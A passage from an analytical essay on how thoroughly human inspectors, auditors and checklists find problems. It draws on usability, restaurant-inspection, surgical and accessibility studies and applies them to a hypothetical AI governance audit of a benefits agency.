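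estimated total = problems the first found × problems the second found / problems both found

Suppose one auditor finds 15 problems in an AI system, another finds 12, and 6 are on both lists. The first auditor found 6 of the second auditor's 12 problems, or half. If the first auditor also found half of all the problems, the total would be 15 × 12 / 6 = 30. Together the two auditors found 15 + 12 − 6 = 21 distinct problems, so 9 would remain unseen.

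Nielsen and Landauer's formula gives almost the same answer. With two evaluators, λ is 2 minus the ratio of the number of problems the pair finds to the average number that one person finds. Here that is 2 − 21/13.5, or 0.44, and dividing 13.5 by 0.44 gives a total of just over 30. They warn that estimates from two or three people vary a great deal. With four people, the standard deviation of the estimated total was 21% of the number of problems observed, and with six it was 9%.

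The estimate also depends on how strictly a reader judges whether two problems are the same. If a stricter reader matches only 4 problems, the estimated total rises to 45 and the number unseen to 22. If a more lenient reader matches 8, the total falls to between 22 and 23, with three or four unseen.

Even with perfect matching, 6 shared problems are not much evidence. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which uses the method to count patients, gives a small-sample version of the formula that adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. With this version, the estimated total for the two auditors is about 29 problems. The usual 95% interval runs from below 21, the number of problems the auditors have already found, to about 39.

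The calculation assumes that the auditors work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. If the auditors tend to miss the same problems, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the system has 50 problems, but both auditors miss 20 of them because they have similar training and neither knows how to investigate what happens to an appeal after someone files it. Of the other 30, the first auditor finds half and the second independently finds 40%. They list 15 and 12 problems, with 6 in common, as before. The formula again gives a total of 30, but 29 problems remain unseen instead of 9, and the auditors could not tell this from their lists.

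A milder version of this happens whenever some problems are easier to find than others, even if none is impossible to find. In a system with 100 problems, half with a detection rate of 0.5 and half with 0.05, two independent auditors would each find 27.5 on average, with about 12.6 in common. The estimated total would be about 60. This is too low because the auditors mostly find the same easy problems, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many problems are left. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes the same effect in lists of patients. When some people are easier to record than others, the lists become positively dependent, meaning that a person on one list is more likely to be on another.

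Dependence can also come from the way people compile the lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also report the case to other registers. The registers therefore overlap more than independent sources would, and the estimated number of cases is too low. The same would happen with two auditors who get all their documents from the same compliance officer. If the auditors instead divide the work, so that one examines the data and the other examines the appeals, they will find few of the same problems and the estimate will be too high. Two lists are not enough to measure dependence, so the French review recommends at least three.

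Briand and colleagues tested the method by having software professionals at NASA inspect requirements documents whose defects were already known. These included one for a cash machine, with 29 defects, and one for a parking garage, with 27. Most of the estimates were too low. They were worst with fewer than four inspectors, when no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or more, Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows for some defects being easier to find than others.

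Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and they reduced the error with a filter based on past experience. According to Briand and colleagues, the filter separates faults that many inspectors found from those that few found, then estimates the total for each group. Faults within a group are more alike in visibility, so the formula's assumption is closer to the truth. The filter cannot help with faults that no inspector can see.

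These estimates are usually too low, so a high estimate is more informative than a low one. If independent auditors estimate that 40 problems remain, they have good reason to continue, but an estimate of 2 may mean either that they have found nearly everything or that they are all looking in the same places.

Planting known faults is a way to estimate what share of faults inspectors find without comparing two inspectors. Briand and colleagues trace its use in software to Mills. If testers find 8 of 10 planted defects, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones. But Musa and colleagues objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. An experimenter could test auditors of the benefits agency by removing the date from a policy, and most of them might notice. It would be much harder to plant a review unit that looks staffed but isn't, so auditors could find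 most of the planted faults and still miss a real fault of that kind.

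## What do inspections miss, and what do they report wrongly?

To find out which reported problems are real, researchers treat each one as a prediction that users will have trouble, and test it by watching people use the system.

### Checking predictions against users

This check can go wrong if the users never reach the part of the system that the reviewer complained about. In *A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation methods*, Maguire and Isherwood (2019) had 16 people with some usability knowledge explore two commercial websites freely, while 16 ordinary users worked through set tasks on the same sites. The reviewers found 166 distinct problems and the user tests found 36. About 17 problems, 9% of the total, were on both lists. If only the problems found in the user tests counted as real, the reviewers' validity would be about 10%. But the tasks kept the users to certain pages,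 so many of the reviewers' other 149 problems may be real ones that no user had a chance to encounter.

Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch (2004), in *Falsification testing for usability inspection method assessment*, describe a fairer way to check evaluators' predictions. The researchers merge the predictions into one list, work out what difficulty each should cause, and write tasks that lead users to it. Their example is the drawing editor in an old version of PowerPoint. Evaluators had predicted trouble because a shape with no fill looks the same as one filled with white, but users have to select and move the two differently. The researchers asked users to draw a box around some objects, set it to "no fill" so that the objects stayed visible, and then move the box. If no user got stuck there, the researchers counted the prediction as a false alarm.

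Such a test can measure validity but not thoroughness, because it sends users to places where evaluators have already reported problems. To count the problems evaluators missed, researchers need other evidence, such as open-ended tests, helpdesk records or observation of real use.

Even a well-designed test depends on who takes part. Cockton and Woolrych tested 12 users on one system and found that different groups of six would have given very different pictures of which problems existed and how severe they were. The choice of participants may matter even more for value failures, because a test of a benefits system with ten claimants might include nobody from the group that the system treats unfairly. Tests can also miss small problems. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) gives the example of two screens that show the same information in different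 places. A user may lose less than a second each time, which an observer would probably not notice, but the delays add up for telephone operators who use the screens all day.

### A hundred students and a drawing editor

Cockton and Woolrych (2001), in *Understanding inspection methods*, used targeted tests to check a large heuristic evaluation. Ninety-nine students, working in about 20 groups, attended a lecture, received a training manual and inspected the PowerPoint drawing editor. The researchers then designed user tasks to provoke every problem the students had predicted.

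The tests showed that 65% of the predictions were false, which implies that 35% were confirmed. Later papers from the same research group give the confirmed share as 31%. The tests also revealed serious problems that none of the groups had reported, although the researchers had not designed the tasks to find such problems.

Many of the false alarms arose because the students did not know the product. In their 2011 paper, Woolrych and colleagues say that dozens of predictions were wrong about what the software could do, because the students had not learned enough from a first look through it. In other predictions, the students underestimated the users, who got past the supposed obstacle so easily that it never affected anyone in the tests.

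A real defect can also be harmless. Cockton and Woolrych mention misleading messages in a status bar that users never read. In the benefits agency, the staff handbook might give the wrong deadline for appeals, but the case system calculates the right one and nobody opens the handbook. An auditor who reported the handbook would correctly identify the error but misjudge its effect on claimants.

Cockton, Woolrych and Hindmarch report in *Reconditioned Merchandise* that the students rarely found problems that took more than trivial inspection to uncover. Some usability problems appear only after a series of steps that each look harmless. Similarly, the failure of the agency's unstaffed review unit shows only when a claimant waits for a decision that never comes.

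The students were beginners and this was one product, but Hvannberg, Law and Lárusdóttir (2007) got a similar result with a different system in *Heuristic evaluation*. Twenty novices inspected a web portal for sharing teaching materials and made 85 distinct predictions. Ten users then carried out tasks based on those predictions. The tests confirmed 32 predictions, so validity was 38%. The users encountered 58 problems, and the researchers put thoroughness at 32/58, or 55%.

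The validity figure may be too low. The researchers counted every unconfirmed prediction as a false alarm, but they had left eight predictions out of the test because these were trivial or depended on particular circumstances. If all eight are among the 53 false alarms, removing them raises validity to 42%. The thoroughness figure is probably too high, because the tasks were based on the evaluators' predictions and gave users less chance to run into other problems. Even with these corrections, the novices raised more false alarms than real problems.

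### Did the list find the problems?

Cockton and Woolrych required their students to name the heuristic that each predicted problem violated. They checked these answers against the training manual's questions for deciding whether a heuristic applied, and report that 69% of the predictions cited an inappropriate one. When students cited the right heuristic and the tests confirmed the problem, the problem tended to be minor or rare. The researchers suspect that students noticed the serious problems through common sense and then chose a heuristic to justify them. They concluded that the students had found most of the problems themselves, with little help from the heuristics.

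There is other evidence for this. Some of the confirmed problems had no credible connection to any heuristic on the list. Many evaluators in the web portal study said they had found a problem first and then struggled to match a heuristic to it. Hvannberg and colleagues also gave half their evaluators Nielsen's heuristics and the other half a list based on cognitive psychology. Validity was 40% with one list and 39% with the other, and thoroughness was 36% with both. We would expect such similar results if the evaluators relied mainly on their own judgment, but also if the two lists were equally helpful. However, an earlier study by two of the same researchers found Nielsen's list significantly better.

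I think the conclusion goes further than the data. A wrong citation does not prove that the list played no part. A student who has just read that a system should give feedback may watch how the editor responds, notice a confusing message, and cite the heuristic about error messages, in which case the list helped even though the citation was wrong. Judging whether a heuristic fits also takes expertise, so a different judge might not have reached 69%. Above all, almost every student had the list, and only a comparison with similar students who didn't have it could show how much it contributed.

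The study shows that the heuristic someone cites for a problem is poor evidence of how they found it. Audit reports that sort findings by criterion have the same weakness. An auditor may list five findings under "transparency" without having used that criterion to find them, and may list none under "contestability" because they never looked for an appeal route.

### More evaluators, more false alarms

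Adding evaluators increases thoroughness but tends to lower validity, because merging their reports keeps every problem that any one of them reported, whether real or false.

To see how these effects combine, suppose a system has 30 real problems, each with a detection rate of 0.3. It also has 100 harmless features that look a little like problems, and each evaluator has a 5% chance of reporting each one.

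| Evaluators | Real problems found | False alarms | Thoroughness | Validity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 30% | 64% | 19% |
| 3 | 20 | 14 | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 6 | 26 | 26 | 88% | 50% | 44% |
| 15 | 30 | 54 | 99% | 36% | 36% |

Effectiveness, which is thoroughness multiplied by validity, is highest with six evaluators. Few real problems remain for additional evaluators to find, but they can still mistake many harmless features for problems.

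Cockton and Woolrych found this pattern in their own data. Effectiveness peaked at seven analysts, stayed the same at eight and then declined slightly. Their chart shows 18 "analysts", but if the data come from the study of 99 students, each is probably a group of about five, and the peak would be at seven groups rather than seven people. Seven is therefore a poor guide to how many auditors to hire.

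The peak also depends on treating misses and false alarms as equally bad. In the invented example, going from 6 evaluators to 15 uncovers between three and four more real problems and adds 27 false alarms, or about eight for each real problem. If checking a false alarm takes an afternoon, the agency would spend about eight afternoons on false alarms for each additional real problem it found. That effort would be justified if the problem were an appeals unit with no staff, but not if it were a misaligned button.

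In Cockton and Woolrych's study, keeping only the problems that at least two people reported would not have helped to separate real problems from false alarms. The rule would have discarded the 13 predictions that had a single source, of which nine were false and four were real. They say that thoroughness, validity and effectiveness would all have dropped. The effect on validity must have been small, because 31% of the single-source predictions were real, about the same as the share of all predictions that the tests confirmed.

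Cockton and Woolrych think it is safer for the analysts to meet and agree on a list, though they warn that a group can also drop real problems and keep false ones. Asking evaluators for their reasons may also help. In later studies of a local transport website, the researchers gave students a longer report form that required them to explain how they found each problem, give evidence that the heuristic applied, and explain why they rejected any problems.

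| Study | Predictions confirmed | Appropriate heuristic cited |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing editor, short form | 31% | 31% |
| Transport website, longer form | 50% | 57% |
| Transport website, repeated | 48% to 63% | 60% |

The last row has a range because the researchers did not test the new predictions, which could all be false (the lower figure) or all be true (the higher one). Cockton, Woolrych and colleagues (2004), in *Changing Analysts’ Tunes*, had introduced the form only to study how analysts make decisions, and the improvement surprised them. They think the form made students more careful. The comparison is weak evidence that the form caused the improvement, since the website may have been easier to judge than the drawing editor. The researchers also did not claim that students using the form found more of the real problems.

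The longer form did show which ways of searching led to false alarms. One group wrote that they had "scanned the website looking for problems", and predicted that a change in background colour would confuse people. The change confused none of the test users, and none commented on it. Another prediction came from trying to buy a ticket with an incorrect credit card number. The site gave no warning, and the user tests confirmed that problem. In the first website study, students who only scanned the pages rejected fewer of their own ideas and raised more false alarms than those who searched systematically or pursued a user's goal.

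### What experts see, and what is missing on paper

All these false-alarm rates come from students. Nielsen's 1992 experiment compared people with different levels of expertise, using the printed record of a call to a telephone banking system. The caller, who wants to move $1,000 between two accounts, enters both accounts, enters the amount in cents as 100000, and confirms the transfer. He hears only then that he does not have access to the function. The actual reason is that he had never authorised the bank to accept transfers by phone.

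| Evaluators | Average share of the 16 problems one person found | Share found by groups |
|---|---|---|
| 31 computer science students with no usability training | 22% | 51% with five people |
| 19 usability specialists | 41% | 74% to 87% with three to five |
| 14 specialists in both usability and telephone systems | 60% | 81% to 90% with two to three |

Much of the difference between the two groups of specialists came from five problems that matter mainly on a telephone. For example, the menu gave the number to press before it described the option, so callers had to remember each number without knowing whether they would need it. More of the telephone specialists (71%) than of the other usability specialists (11%) reported this problem. Nielsen concludes that the telephone specialists knew what goes wrong with this kind of system, and were not necessarily better at usability in general.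 By analogy, an experienced AI auditor who knows nothing about benefits appeals may miss problems that a welfare adviser would see at once.

As in the 1990 experiments, these shares may be too high, because Nielsen compiled the list of 16 problems from the evaluators' own reports and did not check it with users. Six of the 16 were problems he had overlooked himself. We also can't tell from the results whether experts raise fewer false alarms than students.

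Even most of the telephone specialists failed to notice that the final message did not tell the caller how to put things right, for example by sending the bank an authorisation. This was one of the major problems, but only 21% of them noticed it, along with 11% of the other specialists and 6% of the students. To notice it, an evaluator has to think of information that the message leaves out.

Nielsen looked for the same weakness in six heuristic evaluations, three of which used paper versions of a system and three of which used running systems. He classified 46 of the 211 problems in these evaluations as missing elements, meaning things that should have been in the design but weren't.

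| Version inspected | Missing elements found by three evaluators | All problems found by three evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | 58% | 74% |
| Running | 58% | 54% |

In paper versions, missing elements were much harder to find than other problems, but in running systems they were slightly easier to find. Nielsen thinks this is probably because someone using a running system gets stuck when they need the missing element, while someone reading a paper version turns the page. The paper systems were easier to inspect overall, so the two 58% figures don't show that the format makes no difference.

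In the same way, a governance auditor can read a hundred pages of accurate documentation without noticing what was left out. A checklist helps if it names the missing item, because the auditor then has a reason to look for it. For the benefits agency, the checklist would have to include decided appeals, since the agency does have an appeal form and would pass a check for one.

### When expert reviews did as well as user tests

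Some of the best evidence in favour of inspection comes from CUE-4, the fourth of the comparative evaluations that Rolf Molich started. In 2003, Molich and Robin Jeffries persuaded 17 leading usability teams to evaluate the booking website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Eight teams used expert review and nine watched people use the site. Each team could report up to 50 problems.

Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, merged about 600 reports into 145 distinct problems. Expert reviewers and user-testing teams both reported 72 of these. The reviewers alone reported another 34, and the testing teams alone reported the other 39. If we took the user tests as the standard, the experts would have missed 39 of 111 real problems and raised 34 false alarms.

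Lauesen and Musgrove doubted this reading because 54 of the 145 problems were each reported by only one team. Such a problem must count as found only by experts or only by testing teams, whichever method is better. They therefore calculated what would happen if expert and testing teams were equally likely to find any given problem. Their expected figures add up to about 31 problems reported only by experts and 37 reported only by testing teams, very close to the actual 34 and 39. Lauesen and Musgrove found no significant difference between the problems the two methods detected, although the testing teams may have been slightly better at detecting a few.

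Expert reviewers and testing teams differed in their severity ratings. Of the 31 serious problems that only one team reported, 20 came from expert reviewers and 11 from testing teams. If the methods were equal, the testing teams' share would be this small only about 4% of the time. The difference is probably because experts find it hard to judge how much a problem will trouble an ordinary user, and rate it too high.

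CUE-4 gives another reason to keep problems that only one team reported. Testing teams found 24 of these 54 problems, and Lauesen and Musgrove treat a problem found in a user test as real because at least one user encountered it. Requiring two teams to agree would have discarded all 24.

CUE-4 and the student studies measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Cockton and Woolrych sent users to each predicted problem to see whether it existed. The CUE-4 testing teams chose their own tasks without seeing the experts' predictions, so nobody knows how many of the 34 problems that only the experts reported would have shown up in a targeted test. CUE-4 shows that good reviewers and good testers produce similar lists of problems, but both lists may contain false alarms and miss the same real problems.

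The people and their methods also differed. The CUE-4 reviewers were among the best in the world, while Cockton and Woolrych's analysts were students. The hotel website had been in daily use for about a year, so its owners had probably fixed most of the obvious problems. Reviewers could make bookings themselves and so act as their own test users. Lauesen and Musgrove noticed from the reports that both kinds of team had worked hard to think of unusual situations a hotel guest might be in, and they believe this greatly influenced what each team found.

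They expect much worse results when a developer explains an early paper design to evaluators, who then review it screen by screen. Their rule of thumb is that these reviewers miss about half the problems users would have, and that about half the problems they report are false. Reviewers can make these errors even with a working system, as the students who inspected PowerPoint did. Reviewers' knowledge and search methods also seem to matter, but no study here varied any of these factors separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

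Cockton and Woolrych argued in 2002 that methods like heuristic evaluation should be abandoned, but their view later became milder. In *Inspection based evaluations* (2007), they and Lavery called inspection an important low-cost method and said that well-informed practice disproportionately improves analysts' performance.

An AI governance auditor who reads the provider's documents in order, after a briefing from the compliance officer, works much like the reviewers of an early paper design. An auditor who knows benefits law, takes a refused claim through the appeal process and waits for the decision works more like the CUE-4 reviewers. Both could fill in the same checklist, so a reader couldn't tell from the completed form which kind of audit had taken place.

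## Does a written checklist make inspectors find more?

The heuristic evaluations did not include a comparison group that worked without a list. Restaurant inspections make that comparison possible, because health departments keep records of many thousands of visits and one department changed half of its form.

### Half a form in Seattle

The public health department of Seattle and King County inspects roughly 10,000 food businesses, without notice, for violations of about 50 items in the health code. Until 2005, inspectors wrote down whatever violations they noticed. A new form that year listed the "red" items, which officials considered the most common causes of food poisoning, and required inspectors to mark each one as in or out of compliance. Inspectors still checked the less serious "blue" items from memory. *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (Ho, Sherman and Wyman, 2018) treats this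 change as a natural experiment.

The county had rewritten much of the health code at the same time, so the researchers kept only 15 items that meant the same before and after, such as whether food was wholesome and free from spoilage. They confirmed their choices with county staff. They studied 95,087 inspections between 2001 and 2009 by 37 inspectors who had worked with both forms. The county had not trained these inspectors to use the checklist or retrained them on the existing items.

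Comparing only the red items before and after 2005 could be misleading, because restaurants might have become cleaner in those years, or managers stricter. The researchers therefore subtracted the change in the blue items' citation rate from the change in the red items' rate, a method called difference-in-differences. This cancels out anything that affected both kinds of item equally. The remainder is the effect of the checklist, provided the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had before 2005.

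| Items with the same meaning on both forms | Share of inspections citing an item, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red items, moved to the checklist | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Blue items, still recorded from memory | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Food-safety training for all staff, moved from blue to red | 7.5% | 11.0% |

Citations of red items fell by 0.1 percentage points and citations of blue items by 0.2, a difference of 0.1 points in the checklist's favour. When the researchers adjusted for differences between inspectors, restaurants and items, they still detected no effect. They also found no sign that the checklist made inspectors more consistent with each other.

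Ho and colleagues doubt the explanation that inspectors were already catching everything. County inspectors cited hand-washing violations in 3% of inspections, while federal inspectors observed them in 76% of their visits. Habit is a more likely explanation. In 2017 the county's food-safety staff had a median of 15 years in the job, and people with that much experience may inspect a kitchen as they always have and then fill in whatever form they are given.

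In the researchers' main regression, the checklist lowered the odds of a citation by about 1%, with a standard error of about 7%, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 14% lower to 14% higher. They say that their data rule out a moderately large effect, but that depends on what counts as moderate. The study could have missed a 10% increase in the violations inspectors found, which would have been worth having.

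### The item that moved up the page

Inspectors did start citing one item more often, the requirement that all staff have food-safety training. The requirement had not changed, but the county had reclassified it as critical, moved it from near the end of the form to second place, and put it on the checklist. The checklist had made no detectable difference to the other red items, so Ho and colleagues think inspectors responded to the item's new prominence.

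This is plausible, but it rests on one item, and the result is only just statistically significant. The 95% interval for the increase in the odds of a citation runs from a few percent to more than 150%. The study also can't separate the effect of the new label from the effect of the new position.

Making an item prominent can also do harm, because an inspector who spends more time on training records has less time to inspect the food. Ho and colleagues suspect that this change made inspections worse overall. The evidence that training every worker makes kitchens safer is mixed, and none of the six other large metropolitan areas they found with the same requirement treated it as critical. An AI checklist could cause the same problem if it put publishing an ethics statement near the top and handling appeals near the bottom.

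### A thousand prompts in Florida

Florida gave its restaurant inspectors handheld computers that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. In *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, Lee and Jin used inspection records from July 2003 to June 2009 and found that the devices led to 11% more detected violations.

The number of prompts may explain why reminders seem to have worked in Florida but not in Seattle. The Seattle checklist covered about half of the form's 50 items, mostly broad ones that an experienced inspector would know by heart. Florida inspectors had 1,000 specific violations to remember, which is more than anyone can keep in mind.

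Another possibility is that reminders do little for serious violations, which inspectors are unlikely to forget, and the Seattle checklist covered only items that the county considered serious. The Florida evidence for this is mixed. The same two economists reanalysed the Florida records in *A Tale of Repetition* (2014, revised 2018). Their regressions link the device to about 7% more critical violations and 14% more non-critical ones, but also to 16% more "risk factors", a category that includes serious hazards.

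A handheld computer may also make violations quicker to record, in which case reminders would account for only part of the effect. The two studies may not conflict, since an 11% increase is within the range consistent with the Seattle data.

In 2005 the Florida legislature's audit office reported in *Division of Hotels and Restaurants Improves Operations But Not Meeting Inspection Goals* that the state was inspecting food businesses less often than the law required. The office blamed staffing cuts, changes in field procedures and problems with introducing the handheld computers. If inspectors find 11% more violations per visit but make 10% fewer visits, they find no more violations in total.

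### Why surgery doesn't settle the question

Much of the enthusiasm for checklists comes from a study of eight hospitals in eight countries, where surgical teams began using a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. One of the researchers, the surgeon Atul Gawande, later argued in his bestselling book *The Checklist Manifesto* that checklists could improve complex decisions in almost any field.

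The hospitals did much more than adopt a checklist. The researchers told each one where its care was deficient, sent a training video and visited in person. Local leaders gave staff lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The checklist also required team members to introduce themselves and hold briefings, and none of the eight hospitals had a policy of formal team briefings before the study. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist, the training, better teamwork or managers who had become more committed to safety.

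Later research has not identified which part matters. Ho and colleagues cite a 2016 randomised trial by Duclos and colleagues that found no evidence that team training reduced harm to surgical patients. Duclos and colleagues concluded that neither checklists nor team training are "in isolation, magic bullets". In the randomised medical experiments that Ho and colleagues reviewed, 11 main findings favoured the checklist, nine showed no significant difference and one went against it. They found no published measurements of the effects of checklists in aviation, which supporters of checklists often give as an example.

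The medical evidence is therefore fairly encouraging, but it applies only loosely to audits, because surgical checklists are reminders of familiar steps.

Surgical checklists may also work by shifting authority. A nurse who has to read the list aloud has a reason to stop a surgeon who skips a step. This could not have happened in Seattle, where inspectors recorded violations on their own. The eight-hospital study did not test this effect separately. An AI checklist could work this way only if the person holding it had the power to delay a launch.

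### Giving inspectors different jobs

Experiments on software inspection offer little support for checklists. Ho and colleagues counted 11 main findings from randomised experiments on software checklists. None favoured the checklist, five showed no significant difference, two went against it, and four lacked enough information to classify. The count does not show whether each experiment compared the checklist with another structured method or with no method, and a checklist that only matches a good alternative may still be useful.

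Dividing the work between inspectors has worked better. Zhang, Basili and Shneiderman, in *Perspective-based Usability Inspection*, asked 24 professionals at a government organisation to inspect two versions of a web form for collecting data. Half of them used an ordinary list of heuristics and looked for problems of every kind. The others each took the perspective of a new user, an experienced user, or a user who has made an error, and received questions and a procedure suited to that perspective. Those assigned to errors, for example, first worked out what could go wrong in each task, then checked whether the form prevented the error, explained it and let the user recover.

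The pooled reports of three inspectors with separate perspectives listed about 30% more problems than those of three inspectors with the general list. In two earlier experiments with software requirements, which Zhang and colleagues cite, inspectors also did better when each looked for a single class of defect or read from a single point of view.

The web-form experiment was small, and the groups were not perfectly matched. The heuristic group had five programmers and one cognitive researcher, while the perspective group had three of each. The perspective group also had a narrower task and a step-by-step procedure, so it is unclear which of these helped. But everyone had some kind of list, which suggests that how a team divides and uses its lists can matter more than whether it has one.

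At the benefits agency, an audit team could assign one auditor the refused claimant's perspective and another the caseworker's, so that covering both doesn't depend on what the auditors happen to choose.

### A new inspector finds more

In Florida, inspectors usually returned to the same restaurants several times before someone else took over. These changes let Jin and Lee measure the effect of a new inspector, using records of 426,831 inspections by 358 inspectors. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported 9.4 violations on average, 27% more than the 7.4 reported by inspectors who had been there before.

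The number of violations found jumped back up each time a new inspector arrived, so the restaurants had not simply become cleaner. Bribery is also unlikely, because only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine and a separate branch decided the amount. The state was not sending new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants either. New assignments depended largely on who had retired or joined, and the gap remained when the economists allowed for this.

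Jin and Lee consider two other explanations. One is that restaurants learn what their inspector cares about. If the inspector is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperatures, the owner cleans the bathroom and neglects the fridge, so a new inspector with different priorities finds plenty to report. The other is that inspectors pay less attention once they know a place, looking everywhere on the first visit and afterwards mostly checking where they found problems before.

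To separate these explanations, the economists estimated how strict each inspector was from all the restaurants that person visited. After allowing for these differences, a new inspector still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector would have on a second visit. They attribute this to closer attention, which would account for about half to two thirds of the original gap. The decline was also sudden, with the number of critical violations falling by about 0.29 between an inspector's first and second visits but by only about 0.01 between the second and third.

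Inspectors' attention also changes during the day. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations with each successive visit. At that rate, the fourth business of the day receives about 9% fewer citations than if it had come first. Inspectors also cited about 5% fewer violations when a visit risked making them finish late. Two businesses in the same condition can therefore get different results because of the inspector's schedule, even when the inspector uses the same form.

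Differences in strictness between inspectors have a much larger effect than familiarity or fatigue. In Jin and Lee's simulation, assigning Florida's inspectors to restaurants at random, so that more than 80% of visits were first visits, increased the number of critical violations reported by about 18%. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one roughly tripled the number. Nobody knows how many of the additional reports would identify real hazards rather than false alarms.

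### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

In 2014, nine years after King County introduced its checklist, Ho and Becky Elias of the county's food-safety programme began a randomised trial of peer review, assigning half the inspection staff to take part. Ho explains that these inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, scored the violations independently and then discussed their differences.

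*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports that the pairs disagreed on 60% of visits, even though both inspectors saw the same kitchen at the same time. That figure counts a visit as a disagreement if the inspectors differed on any violation, so it does not imply an any-two agreement of 40%. Two inspectors who agree on nine violations and differ on a tenth have disagreed about the visit, but their any-two agreement is 90%.

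Some disagreements are about how to classify a violation, because the health code's categories overlap. If sanitiser is left on a surface that touches food, one inspector might record unsafe food and another cross-contamination. Inspectors can't tell from a checklist with both items which to choose, but they can agree on a rule by discussing it. In weekly sessions, the staff used their disagreements to identify difficult items and write guidance on them.

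Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both halves of the trial had carried out alone. Peer review had increased the number of violations they cited by 17% to 19%. According to Stanford Lawyer, the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations. This brought them closer to their stricter colleagues and made the results more consistent. The county has since made peer review standard practice.

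As with surgery, the programme combined several changes, so we can't tell from the trial whether joint visits, discussion or new guidance mattered most. But because Ho had a randomly chosen comparison group, we can be fairly confident that the programme as a whole caused the increase. Adding a checklist in the same department had produced no detectable change.

### Which explanations have support?

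Of these interventions, peer review has the strongest evidence that it makes inspectors report more. The evidence for fresh eyes is also good, though it comes from ordinary records rather than a randomised trial. Reminders seem to help when the list is long and specific, but there is little evidence that they help experienced inspectors with a short list of familiar items. The evidence for salience comes from one item in one county. Shifting authority is a plausible explanation for the results in surgery, but it still needs to be tested separately.

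The food-safety studies count what inspectors report but don't check how much of it is real. The higher count could mean that peer review taught lenient inspectors to recognise real hazards, or that it taught them to cite trivial ones as their colleagues did.

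## How well do checklists find ethical, privacy and accessibility failures?

Most of the inspectors described so far were looking for confusing screens or unsafe kitchens, but an AI auditor is more likely to look for unfair decisions, lost privacy or no way to appeal. These value failures differ from usability problems in several ways, most of which make inspection less reliable.

### Why value failures are harder to inspect

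Usability researchers can confirm reported problems by watching users, but auditors can't confirm most value failures this way. A claimant wrongly refused by a biased model gets the same letter as everyone else it refuses. To detect the bias, someone has to compare many cases and choose a definition of fairness. Auditors therefore seldom learn which of their findings were wrong, and researchers struggle to measure thoroughness and validity. Mougouei, Pham and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts* that research on human value violations in software has concentrated on detecting them without explaining how they arise, which makes reported violations hard to verify.

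People also disagree about what counts as harm. Nearly everyone would call it a problem if users couldn't find the search box, but people differ over whether a benefits agency may search claimants' bank records for signs of fraud. Two auditors with the same evidence may report different failures because they hold different values. Vague goals and criteria already cause usability evaluators to disagree, and differing values lower agreement further.

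An AI system may harm people who never use it. At the benefits agency, caseworkers use the system, but its results affect claimants. The CUE-4 reviewers could book a hotel room as a guest would, but an auditor who clicks through a caseworker's screens learns little about how a refusal affects a claimant, and is therefore more likely to miss harms to claimants.

Many ethical, privacy and accessibility failures also involve something missing, such as staff for a review unit or consent for a data set. Nielsen found that evaluators who work on paper easily overlook missing elements, which makes their evaluations less thorough.

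Some audit questions have definite answers on record, such as whether the agency decided any appeals last year, and a law or standard may set the criterion in advance. Auditors answering these questions should therefore agree more often than usability evaluators do.

Measurements from accessibility, security and privacy give some idea of how these differences balance out.

### Accessibility criteria designed for agreement

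An accessible website is one that disabled people can use. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0, published by the World Wide Web Consortium, list success criteria for accessibility, so a WCAG review is very similar to a checklist audit. Under the guidelines, a criterion is reliably testable if at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would reach the same conclusion.

In *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?*, Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2012) asked 25 experienced evaluators to audit four web pages for accessibility. Agreement between evaluators averaged 70% to 75% and almost never reached 80%. The error rate was about 29%.

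These agreement figures can't be compared directly with the much lower ones from usability studies, which measure any-two agreement and can fall to zero. The figures here are the share of evaluators who gave the majority answer on an item, which can't fall below half when the only answers are pass and fail. If 25 evaluators decided by tossing coins, that share would average 58%.

Trained novices agreed with one another as much as the experienced evaluators did, but scored 6% to 13% lower on validity. Agreement figures alone therefore couldn't show which group was more often right.

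Pooling two independent reports helped. Two experienced evaluators together caught at most 76% of the true problems, with 24% false positives. In *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations* (Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues, 2016), one novice found 55% of the true problems, and two working separately found 78% between them, about as many as the experienced pair. But the novices raised far more false alarms, with a correctness score of only 54%, so expertise in this case mainly helped people recognise what was not a problem.

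An earlier experiment, *The Expertise Effect on Web Accessibility Evaluation Methods* (Brajnik and colleagues, 2011), found a larger gap between what experts and non-experts could detect. Evaluators used the Barrier Walkthrough, which assesses a page separately for different groups, such as blind people and people with motor impairments. Three experts were enough to find all the problems, while it took 14 non-experts to do the same. Reports also became more diverse as evaluators were added, so a larger team finds more problems but has more differences to reconcile.

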